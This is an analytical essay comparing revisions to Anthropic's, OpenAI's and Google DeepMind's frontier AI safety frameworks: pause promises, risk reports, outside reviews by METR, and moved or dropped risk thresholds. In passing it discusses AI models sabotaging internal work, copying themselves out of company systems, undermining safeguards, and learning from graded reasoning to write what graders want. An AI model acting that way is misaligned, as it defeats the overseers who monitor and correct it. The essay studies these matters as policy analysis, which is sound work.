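Some safeguards are out of one company's reach. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers even when they make stealing the weights a top priority. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

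However, the rewrite demoted the old policy's next security standard, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, one level below SL5. They describe SL4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. RAND considers SL5 impossible today, but that doesn't show that SL4 is also impossible.

Karnofsky's broader argument covers both. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. On this account, a company could reach the standard, or at least get much closer to it, if it stopped advancing its models for long enough. The old promise was meant for that situation. Whether Anthropic was right to drop it then depends on whether such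 a pause would make the world safer, which in turn depends on rivals.

Instead of withdrawing the promise, Anthropic could have loosely defined the higher safety levels, which it had left mostly undefined, and declared that it met them. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The critics who most dislike version 3.0 would probably have found loose definitions harder to detect and forgive than an open withdrawal.

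Anthropic wrote that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had gained little traction at the US federal level. Karnofsky agreed with this description of the political climate but said that it was not new by February 2026 and had not prompted the revision.

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic's leaders of treating politics as something they cannot influence. In his view, a company forced to abandon a safety promise because governments won't act should have spent years demanding that they act, and should have said loudly that their inaction was why it was dropping the promise. The charge was fair in February, but in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for every frontier company to give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems. That is closer to what the critics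 wanted, though it came seven months after the company had dropped its promise.

A company that has to pause when its models cross a danger threshold has an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but expected it to grow.

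Anthropic had just made such a decision on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, when it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automated AI research. It admitted in the same notice that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so that it would not have to rely on that judgement alone.

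This is the strongest of the five reasons, because it would hold even if rivals behaved well and governments were eager to regulate. Anthropic reduced its stake in deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold by removing the pause, but it could also have let someone else make that decision. Version 3.0 leaves the decision with the company. Some pressure remains, though less than before, because the decision still has consequences, including compulsory outside review.

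### Company plans and industry recommendations

A table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do at each threshold alongside what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe |
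| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Apply ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security around RAND SL4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on its models' capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems won't carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
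| Automated research | Security research, monitoring of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the developer's own staff and the models themselves, probably with security around RAND SL4 |

The gap between the two columns is wider for greater dangers. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. Its recommendation for automated research is very demanding. For example, a developer would have to show that even its chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

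Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with weapons), controls on which trusted customers may bypass the classifiers, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security measures against theft. The company may change the details but promises to keep the safeguards at least as robust overall.

This is only partly reassuring. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed attacks by sophisticated insiders from the list of threats that ASL-3 security must stop. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy leaves it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining unconditional commitments.

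The clearest loss is the commitment to SL4 security. Before February 2026, Anthropic would have needed roughly SL4 security to go past the next level. Now it recommends SL4 to everyone but doesn't promise to meet it. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have offered more in exchange without giving up much, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve deployment of models above a certain capability.

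### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

To keep up the pressure on its own staff, Anthropic now has to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic's plans in the first edition included unconventional security research, automated attacks on its own systems that would find more weaknesses than hundreds of outside testers, and central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The goals are not binding and Anthropic may change them, but it says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it can't reach it.

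Karnofsky expects this to work better than a threat to pause. The promise behind ASL-3 had pushed many departments to work together on resisting jailbreaks, and Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would otherwise have become as good at it. But work towards the next level lacked the same urgency, because staff saw those requirements as abstract and out of reach. Karnofsky compares them to runners, who go faster when they try to beat a personal best than when they try to beat the world record.

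The comparison assumes that Anthropic was motivated mainly by the goal and that the penalty for missing it mattered little. Karnofsky believes that most of the pressure came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that its leaders had publicly backed the goal, and that fear of embarrassment is enough to preserve that pressure. Mowshowitz doubts that embarrassment will provide the same incentive. The ASL-3 experience is the best evidence that a public goal can move the company, but it can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic reached that goal while its policy still threatened a halt.

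Anthropic reported the first results on 2 April 2026, 37 days after the rewrite. It said it had met two goals by launching the security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for them. Anthropic could do both without giving up anything commercially, so neither goal tested whether it would make a commercial sacrifice to follow the Roadmap.

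### Risk Reports and the trigger for outside review

Anthropic also committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. AI companies already publish system cards when they release models, describing each model's abilities and test results. A Risk Report is meant to go further by bringing together the evidence on what models can do, how they could cause harm and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic must then estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also review earlier decisions and list where its practice differed from what it had described.

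The reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, including any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Williams and Freund consider this a real step forward because a model can be dangerous before its release. They also know of no other frontier company that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a report's assessment is adequate and what to do in response.

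Anthropic can now report that the risk is high and carry on. Under the old promise, that conclusion would have required it to stop unless the exception applied. Karnofsky therefore expects reports to be more honest. But they also constrain the company less, and Williams and Freund doubt that an alarming report would get the reaction that a pause would.

Outside review could make up for some of that, but the policy requires it only for reports that meet two conditions. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The second is that Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a competent outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can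 decide that the redactions meet the second condition.

When a review does happen, the terms are fairly strong. The reviewers see everything that Anthropic can legally show them. They cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Apart from confidential details, they can publish what they like, including criticism of how the company behaved during the review.

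Karnofsky says the trigger is narrow because of the risk of choosing the wrong reviewer. People are likely to trust a reviewer who has seen secret evidence, and a company that thinks the verdict is unfair can't easily respond without revealing that evidence. Reviewers without conflicts of interest are also scarce, because AI safety is a small field in which many Anthropic employees have friends, and those employees could become major donors to its organisations. Karnofsky concedes that the trigger should ideally come earlier and attributes the later trigger partly to lack of time.

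Anthropic has since adjusted the arrangement in several small revisions, which it lists in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

- Version 3.1, from 2 April, added the sentence about pausing voluntarily. The company said it had been free to do so all along, so the change did not restore the duty.
- Version 3.2, from 29 April, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a whole report or part of one. This is the most useful of the changes, because someone other than the company's managers can now start a review at any capability level. Anthropic may keep such a review private.
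- Version 3.3, from 26 May, refined the rules for publishing an analysis of a single model between reports.
- Version 3.4, from 8 July, lets a report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, and lets Anthropic divide the sections among several reviewers.

The last change is convenient, since few organisations know both biology and AI misalignment well. But it also lets Anthropic meet the requirement without any one reviewer judging the whole report.

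### How the reports have held up

Anthropic let outsiders examine its reasoning about risk well before its new policy obliged it to. In October 2025, before adopting the policy, it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) alongside an internal review and another by METR. The report concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing an unredacted version.

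The August 2026 Risk Report is the best test so far of Karnofsky's prediction that such reports would produce candour. In it Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also disclosed several of its own lapses, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to write what the grader wants to see. It had also let AI agents with access to sensitive resources run without restrictions or monitoring. A company that only wanted to look good would have left these lapses out, so the reports have produced some of the candour Karnofsky predicted.

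METR's review of the misalignment section, published on 20 October, is more critical of the analysis. Anthropic had based its case on eight linked claims, including that the models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of any misalignment that remained. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

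They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters for a policy without a pause commitment because, if the risk is low due to the models' limited abilities, it will rise as the models improve, and Anthropic's methods may not show when that has happened.

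The review also fell short of the full outside review that the policy describes. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's check. Still, a reviewer working under a veto depends on the company's goodwill to publish, and readers might not have learned of a review that Anthropic had blocked.

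The terms then improved. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. The company shared extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on the removed information.

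METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The old worry about thresholds therefore remains under the rewritten policy. Reasonable people with much the same evidence can still disagree about whether a model has crossed one, and Anthropic still makes the decision. But the public can now read a well-informed second opinion.

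Writing in September, before these reviews came out, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a real check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever access it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors.

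The two autumn reviews weaken the claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it, because METR publicly found fault with the company's methods and suggested that a model may have crossed a threshold. But METR still has no power to make Anthropic wait, even if it says publicly that the company is wrong.

### The argument over broken promises

Almost nobody in the debate wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had once promised to. Mowshowitz says so explicitly, and Habryka thinks the old policy was so unworkable that Anthropic was right to abandon it and should never have published it. Both also think a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is the right decision. But Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before any model made the change necessary.

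Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they knew about the exception, so they saw less of a loss than others did. They compared three options: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and using the exception, or dropping it openly and adding other measures. They preferred the last. They still fear that one of the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could cite version 3.0 as a reason to drop its own pause commitment without adopting Risk Reports or a Roadmap.

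Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision by whether it improves the policy, without a strong presumption against loosening. If people treat every loosening as a betrayal, companies will either keep bad rules or promise very little in the first place. He says the first policy would have been far less ambitious if its audience had been stricter about loosening.

Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the enforcement mechanism. No court enforces a voluntary promise, so it binds a company only if breaking it is unpleasant. This seems right, because a promise adds nothing to a company's own judgement if the company may drop it whenever it can argue that doing so is better. Karnofsky's concern is better met by penalising a company less if it gives its reasons early than if it quietly changes the text just before a release.

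The size of Anthropic's penalty should depend on what it gained from the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments while governments were still open to stricter regulation. Thomas accepts that the policy helped somewhat with recruitment, but less than talk of Anthropic not advancing the AI frontier. Thomas disputes the point about regulation because the policy was supposed to make if-then rules easier to write into law. Karnofsky has seen many claims that people made important plans around the promise, but few with details of who promised what to whom.

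The dispute has already changed how some people read the new text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said after the rewrite that Anthropic was "committed" to doing as well as or better than its competitors if all of them were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz and Habryka both objected to the word "committed" and suggested that the company say what it intends.

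In late October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still called Anthropic "a frustrating company" that might be the best available option and still not be good enough. But Mowshowitz had also promised to publicly admit to having been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The company's pause on general releases of new advanced models, which began in November, is the closest it has come to meeting that condition.

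## Dropped risk categories and moved thresholds

A developer can also weaken its framework without withdrawing any promise, by narrowing the "if" in an if-then commitment. Suppose a company promises strong safeguards for any model that can help a novice make a pathogen. If it raises the threshold to models that can replace an expert, the promise reads almost the same, but fewer models trigger it. The company could also stop tracking biological risks, in which case no model would trigger the safeguards.

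Some of these edits are right, because tracking a danger that can't become catastrophic wastes testing time. An edit is easier to defend if the company made it after learning something about the danger, so the reason it gave matters as much as whether the edit loosened or tightened the policy.

### OpenAI's categories and levels

OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 tracked four risk categories and graded each from Low to Critical. The April 2025 version tracked fewer categories and kept only the top two levels.

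| Item | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | It doesn't fit the criteria, which require severe harm |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, together with biological and chemical weapons | Research category | Nobody can study them fully without classified information, and physical barriers are high |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Research category | Its threat models are not mature enough |
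| AI research done by AI | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Tracked separately, as self-improvement | It is a distinct and potentially irremediable risk |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical | Each remaining level maps to specific duties |
| Release | Only models that score Medium or lower with safeguards in place | High models too, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Stronger models need safeguards that OpenAI can rely on |

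OpenAI attributed the update to a year of experience, work on threat models and evaluations, outside consultations, and other companies' frameworks. It cited no particular experiment or test result in explaining the category changes.

OpenAI commits to much less for a research category than for a tracked one. It promises to develop threat models and tests and to share summaries of its findings where feasible, but it sets no capability threshold at which it must stop. The difference is large for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to survive, copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Under OpenAI's 2023 text, a model that could do this with minimal instruction, or steal its own weights, was rated Critical, and OpenAI could not develop it further unless safeguards lowered the score. In the 2025 text, OpenAI plans to respond to the danger by making autonomous replication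 a tracked category, so it would have to amend its framework before it was required to act.

Two other research categories impose more immediate requirements. Because of the risk from long-range autonomy, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High in any tracked area. If the model tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work.

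The case for moving the nuclear weapons category is fairly good. A model can't supply fissile material, and a company without access to classified knowledge can't easily tell whether an answer would help a weapons programme. OpenAI also still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons. But these are mostly reasons why the risk is hard to measure, and it may still be large.

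Under its 2023 rule, OpenAI could already release a model with High capability if safeguards lowered its score to Medium. It scored each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them, and only the second score decided whether it could release the model. People sometimes overstate the change by reading the new rule as permission to release models that the old rule banned.

OpenAI replaced the test for protected models. Staff used to run the same evaluations on the protected model and compare the result with a written scale. Now the Safety Advisory Group judges from the Safeguards Report whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is a better way to assess defences such as account monitoring, which a capability test can't measure. But the written scale described the level that a protected model had to stay below, and the new standard gives outsiders no such description.

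### Thresholds that moved within a category

OpenAI also changed the thresholds in the categories it kept, raising some and lowering others. In biology, it raised the threshold for Critical, its strictest level. The 2023 text rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone at all to create a known biological or chemical threat. The 2025 text drops that clause and rates a model that helps a novice create a known threat as High, so OpenAI need not stop developing it. A model that helped an expert create a new threat used to be rated High, but the 2025 text mentions new threats only at Critical. It rates a model Critical only if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the most serious class of biological agents, or can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a new or regulated biological threat without human intervention.

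OpenAI lowered its threshold for classing a model as Critical in cybersecurity. Previously, the model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no system could ever do. Now it has to be able to do this in many well-defended critical systems. Astra, which OpenAI classed as Critical in September 2026, might not have met the older threshold, although a model can also qualify through new kinds of attack, and that criterion is nearly the same in both versions.

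For AI research, OpenAI's 2023 example was a model that could find and confirm a twofold improvement in computing efficiency by itself. In 2025 OpenAI replaced this with either a superhuman research agent or a much larger effect on the company's progress, with its models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. A company that waits for several months of such progress will learn well after the fact that it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling the sustained pace a lagging indicator and the research agent a leading one.

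OpenAI also weakened its commitment to look for unknown risks. In 2023 it promised to search continually for dangers missing from its list, which it called "almost certainly not exhaustive". In 2025 it promised only to review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave nine of twelve companies a score of zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, and noted that OpenAI's beta framework had contained such a commitment.

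### Whether persuasion meets OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for frontier AI to cause severe harm through this capability.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of 2021.
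- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once it has begun.

OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm when it removed persuasion as a risk category, but did not go through the other criteria. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and said it would handle the rest through other measures, including rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of influence operations. These rules and limits restrict what customers and models may do, but don't require OpenAI to hold back a model because it has become too persuasive.

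Much better evidence on AI persuasion has appeared since. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

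The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

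Another of the experiments measured behaviour by asking participants to talk to an AI or a professional canvasser, then letting them give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

But when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift after about four and a half months.

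Persuasion easily meets OpenAI's standard of measurability, since researchers can compare how persuasive models are with people and with one another. It probably also meets the "net new" standard. In 2021 a campaign could hire good canvassers, but it couldn't buy a system more persuasive than an expert and run it in any number of conversations at once.

The other three criteria are harder to meet. Influence fades, so a society could correct a mistaken belief over time, but an election result stands even if voters change their minds a month later. The effect of a well-timed campaign needs to last only until polling day. On plausibility, Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could win over its auditors, which could lead to severe harm unrelated to elections. Their experiments did not test this, and persuading a stranger about a policy is quite different from persuading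 a suspicious auditor.

OpenAI's argument is strongest on severity. It defines severity by deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a manipulated election doesn't qualify unless it leads to violence or economic ruin. But in 2023, OpenAI had justified the High level for persuasion by its effect on elections, and the Critical level by the power to control nation-states. OpenAI decided that these outcomes didn't belong in this framework without citing evidence that they had become less likely.

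That is a defensible decision about scope, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI removed persuasion. Research categories are for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear weapons there and could have done the same with persuasion, which would have obliged it to keep developing threat models and tests. It did keep some related work. The research categories mention social engineering and deception, both of which OpenAI had placed under persuasion in the 2023 text.

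The removal may also have spared OpenAI an awkward decision about whether to rate its models High for persuasion. The 2023 scale put a model at Medium if it was as persuasive as a typical person, and at High if it matched a "country-wide change agent". The systems in the experiments, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, are clearly beyond Medium. It is debatable whether beating champion debaters in a chat window amounts to High, because a national leader's influence depends on more than skill in conversation. If OpenAI had rated a model High, it would have needed safeguards that brought the model back down to Medium. The experiments suggest that making the model write less and more slowly would work, but few customers would want that.

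### Google DeepMind's new category

Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision. The new threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind required severe harm, but it judged that manipulation could cause it. Regulation has since made manipulation part of OpenAI's legal duties as well.

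Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 and found that the same revision made several of Google DeepMind's older thresholds vaguer. For AI research, version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Google DeepMind also merged two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one that has none, and replaced specific descriptions of dangerous biological and chemical help with "uplift in reference scenarios".

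A company that replaces a numerical threshold with a vaguer one can act earlier or later than the number would have required, and outsiders can't show that it broke its word in either case. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes and conclude that, without one, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them. They add that the company may not have changed its internal practice.

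### Anthropic's thresholds in 2024

Anthropic made a similar move away from numbers in October 2024, when it replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, Anthropic does more testing and speeds up its work on safeguards, but no longer has to apply the ASL-3 safeguards.

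Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now thought such abilities did not call for ASL-3. It cited no new evidence. The change may also have made an existing practice official. Earlier that year, a critic had complained that the company's May evaluation report treated the 50% mark as an early warning, although the policy made it a threshold. Anthropic later admitted it had swapped the tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, and said the policy was ambiguous about whether it had to.

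Under the new version, Anthropic also no longer had to spend 1% of a model's training compute on drawing out its abilities during testing, or to leave a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous level. The company disclosed that in one domain its latest tests had not been designed to establish the buffer, and said that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It had also missed its three-month testing deadline by three days, and it doubled the interval to six months. Anthropic did cite evidence for these changes, but the evidence was its own difficulty in following the rules, which is little indication of whether the models were safer than it had thought.

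SaferAI criticised the revision at once. Henry Papadatos, who later worked on the comparison of twelve frameworks, objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with general aims and was asking the public to trust it to meet them. Papadatos had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic gained experience, and warned that vague thresholds are easy to move when competition gets tougher.

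Papadatos used the example of Anthropic replacing the 50% success rate with a new threshold for AI research: the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to accelerate AI progress dramatically. The new threshold is certainly much higher, but the contrast between a precise old policy and a vague new one is overstated. Another passage of the 2023 text treated the replication tasks as only illustrative, and a participant in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* noted that the old policy had never specified any evaluation in full detail.

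Anthropic also tightened the policy in version 2.0 by reversing the burden of proof. Previously, a model was acceptable if it scored below the threshold on chosen tests. Under the new version, staff had to show that the model was far enough from the threshold, which is why Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 while it was still unsure about the model's biology capabilities. The vaguer policy therefore led to safeguards in a case that a fixed test might have missed, but only because Anthropic was willing to admit doubt.

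Some removals got little attention. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the 2023 and 2024 policies, points out that "containment" in the 2023 version covered both the risk that models might copy themselves out of the company's systems and the risk that thieves might steal them. The 2024 version covered only security against theft. Anthropic also stopped requiring protection against distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's answers, at its lower ASL-2 level, reasoning that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough for this to matter.

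### Two edits before the first ASL-3 model

Anthropic made its next two revisions shortly before 22 May 2025, when it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. In version 2.1, from 31 March, it dropped a requirement to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built a model at the level below. Under that requirement, Anthropic would have had to say how it would recognise an ASL-4 model by the time it built its first ASL-3 model.

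Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and that defining a whole level in advance therefore added complexity for little benefit. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The argument is reasonable and does not depend on new evidence. But reconsidering a list of thresholds is much easier than writing the next set of tests before they are needed, and Anthropic made the change 52 days before the deadline.

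Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It narrowed the list of people from whom the company had to protect its model weights by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The earlier text had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised.

Anthropic's technical reason was that the biological danger at this level comes from many people using a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak that works on every question is more likely to cause than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic judged that they added little to the risk. In AI research, Anthropic's concern at this level was models sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

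The argument about sabotage is sound, but the one about biology is weaker because a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but it can't recall stolen weights. The small number of possible thieves makes a theft less likely but doesn't limit the damage it could do.

Anthropic cited no new evidence for the edit. It could have made the same argument at any time since October 2024, but made it just before it had to meet the standard. *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* (2025), by the watchdog group the Midas Project, argued that last-minute changes had weakened the policy. Staff probably compared the company's security with the policy's text before the launch and found that they couldn't promise to stop insiders with good access. If so, Anthropic was right not to claim protection it lacked.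 But the original commitment would have required it to improve its security or delay the model, and it changed the commitment instead.

### What version 3.0 left out

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite changed the list of dangers as well as the promise to pause. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list, leaving only chemical and biological ones. It also removed references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that these had never been a formal category, only a capability under "active assessment". Anthropic gave no reason for either removal, but Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

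Anthropic could have justified dropping nuclear weapons with the same reasons OpenAI gave. Its removal of cyber operations is harder to explain. Within seven months, OpenAI had a model that it considered Critical in that area, so the removal looks badly timed even if Anthropic was handling the danger under other policies. A paragraph of explanation would have let readers judge whether Anthropic had reassessed the risk or only tidied the document.

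In the same version, Anthropic added a category for AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later catastrophe more likely. This covers some of what the 2024 text lost by no longer mentioning containment.

In May 2026, version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy broadened the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons to include those that could cause damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Previously, the damage had to be "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. But the new version also requires a model to do more to reach the threshold. Under the February text, it was enough for a model to significantly help a moderately resourced team. Now it must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic said that this tracked the threat of concern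 more closely, but did not cite a study. Which change matters more depends on whether models first become useful assistants for making the most destructive weapons or full substitutes for an expert in making somewhat less destructive ones.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
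|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or can speed up AI progress dramatically |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate levels with their own safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
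| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly |

The largest change came in version 3.0, which removed the lower of the two levels. A model reached that level if it could do an entry-level researcher's job, and Anthropic then had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had dealt with them. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to this, although its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. Anthropic's models were approaching the level when the company removed it. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the level but that this was getting hard to establish.

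Anthropic described the April change as mainly a clarification. Readers had asked whether "two years of progress in one" meant that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, or only that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is more demanding because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A footnote explains that if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, progress at twice that rate means a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement in a year.

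The July change raised the threshold again. Suppose progress without AI's help has slowed to threefold a year because the easy discoveries are gone, but AI systems do enough research to keep actual progress at ninefold. One year then brings as much progress as two years would without AI (3 × 3 = 9), which meets version 3.1's requirement that AI double the pace of progress. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest earlier rate sustained over at least three generations of models. If that rate was also ninefold a year, actual progress would have to reach 81-fold a year (9 × 9).

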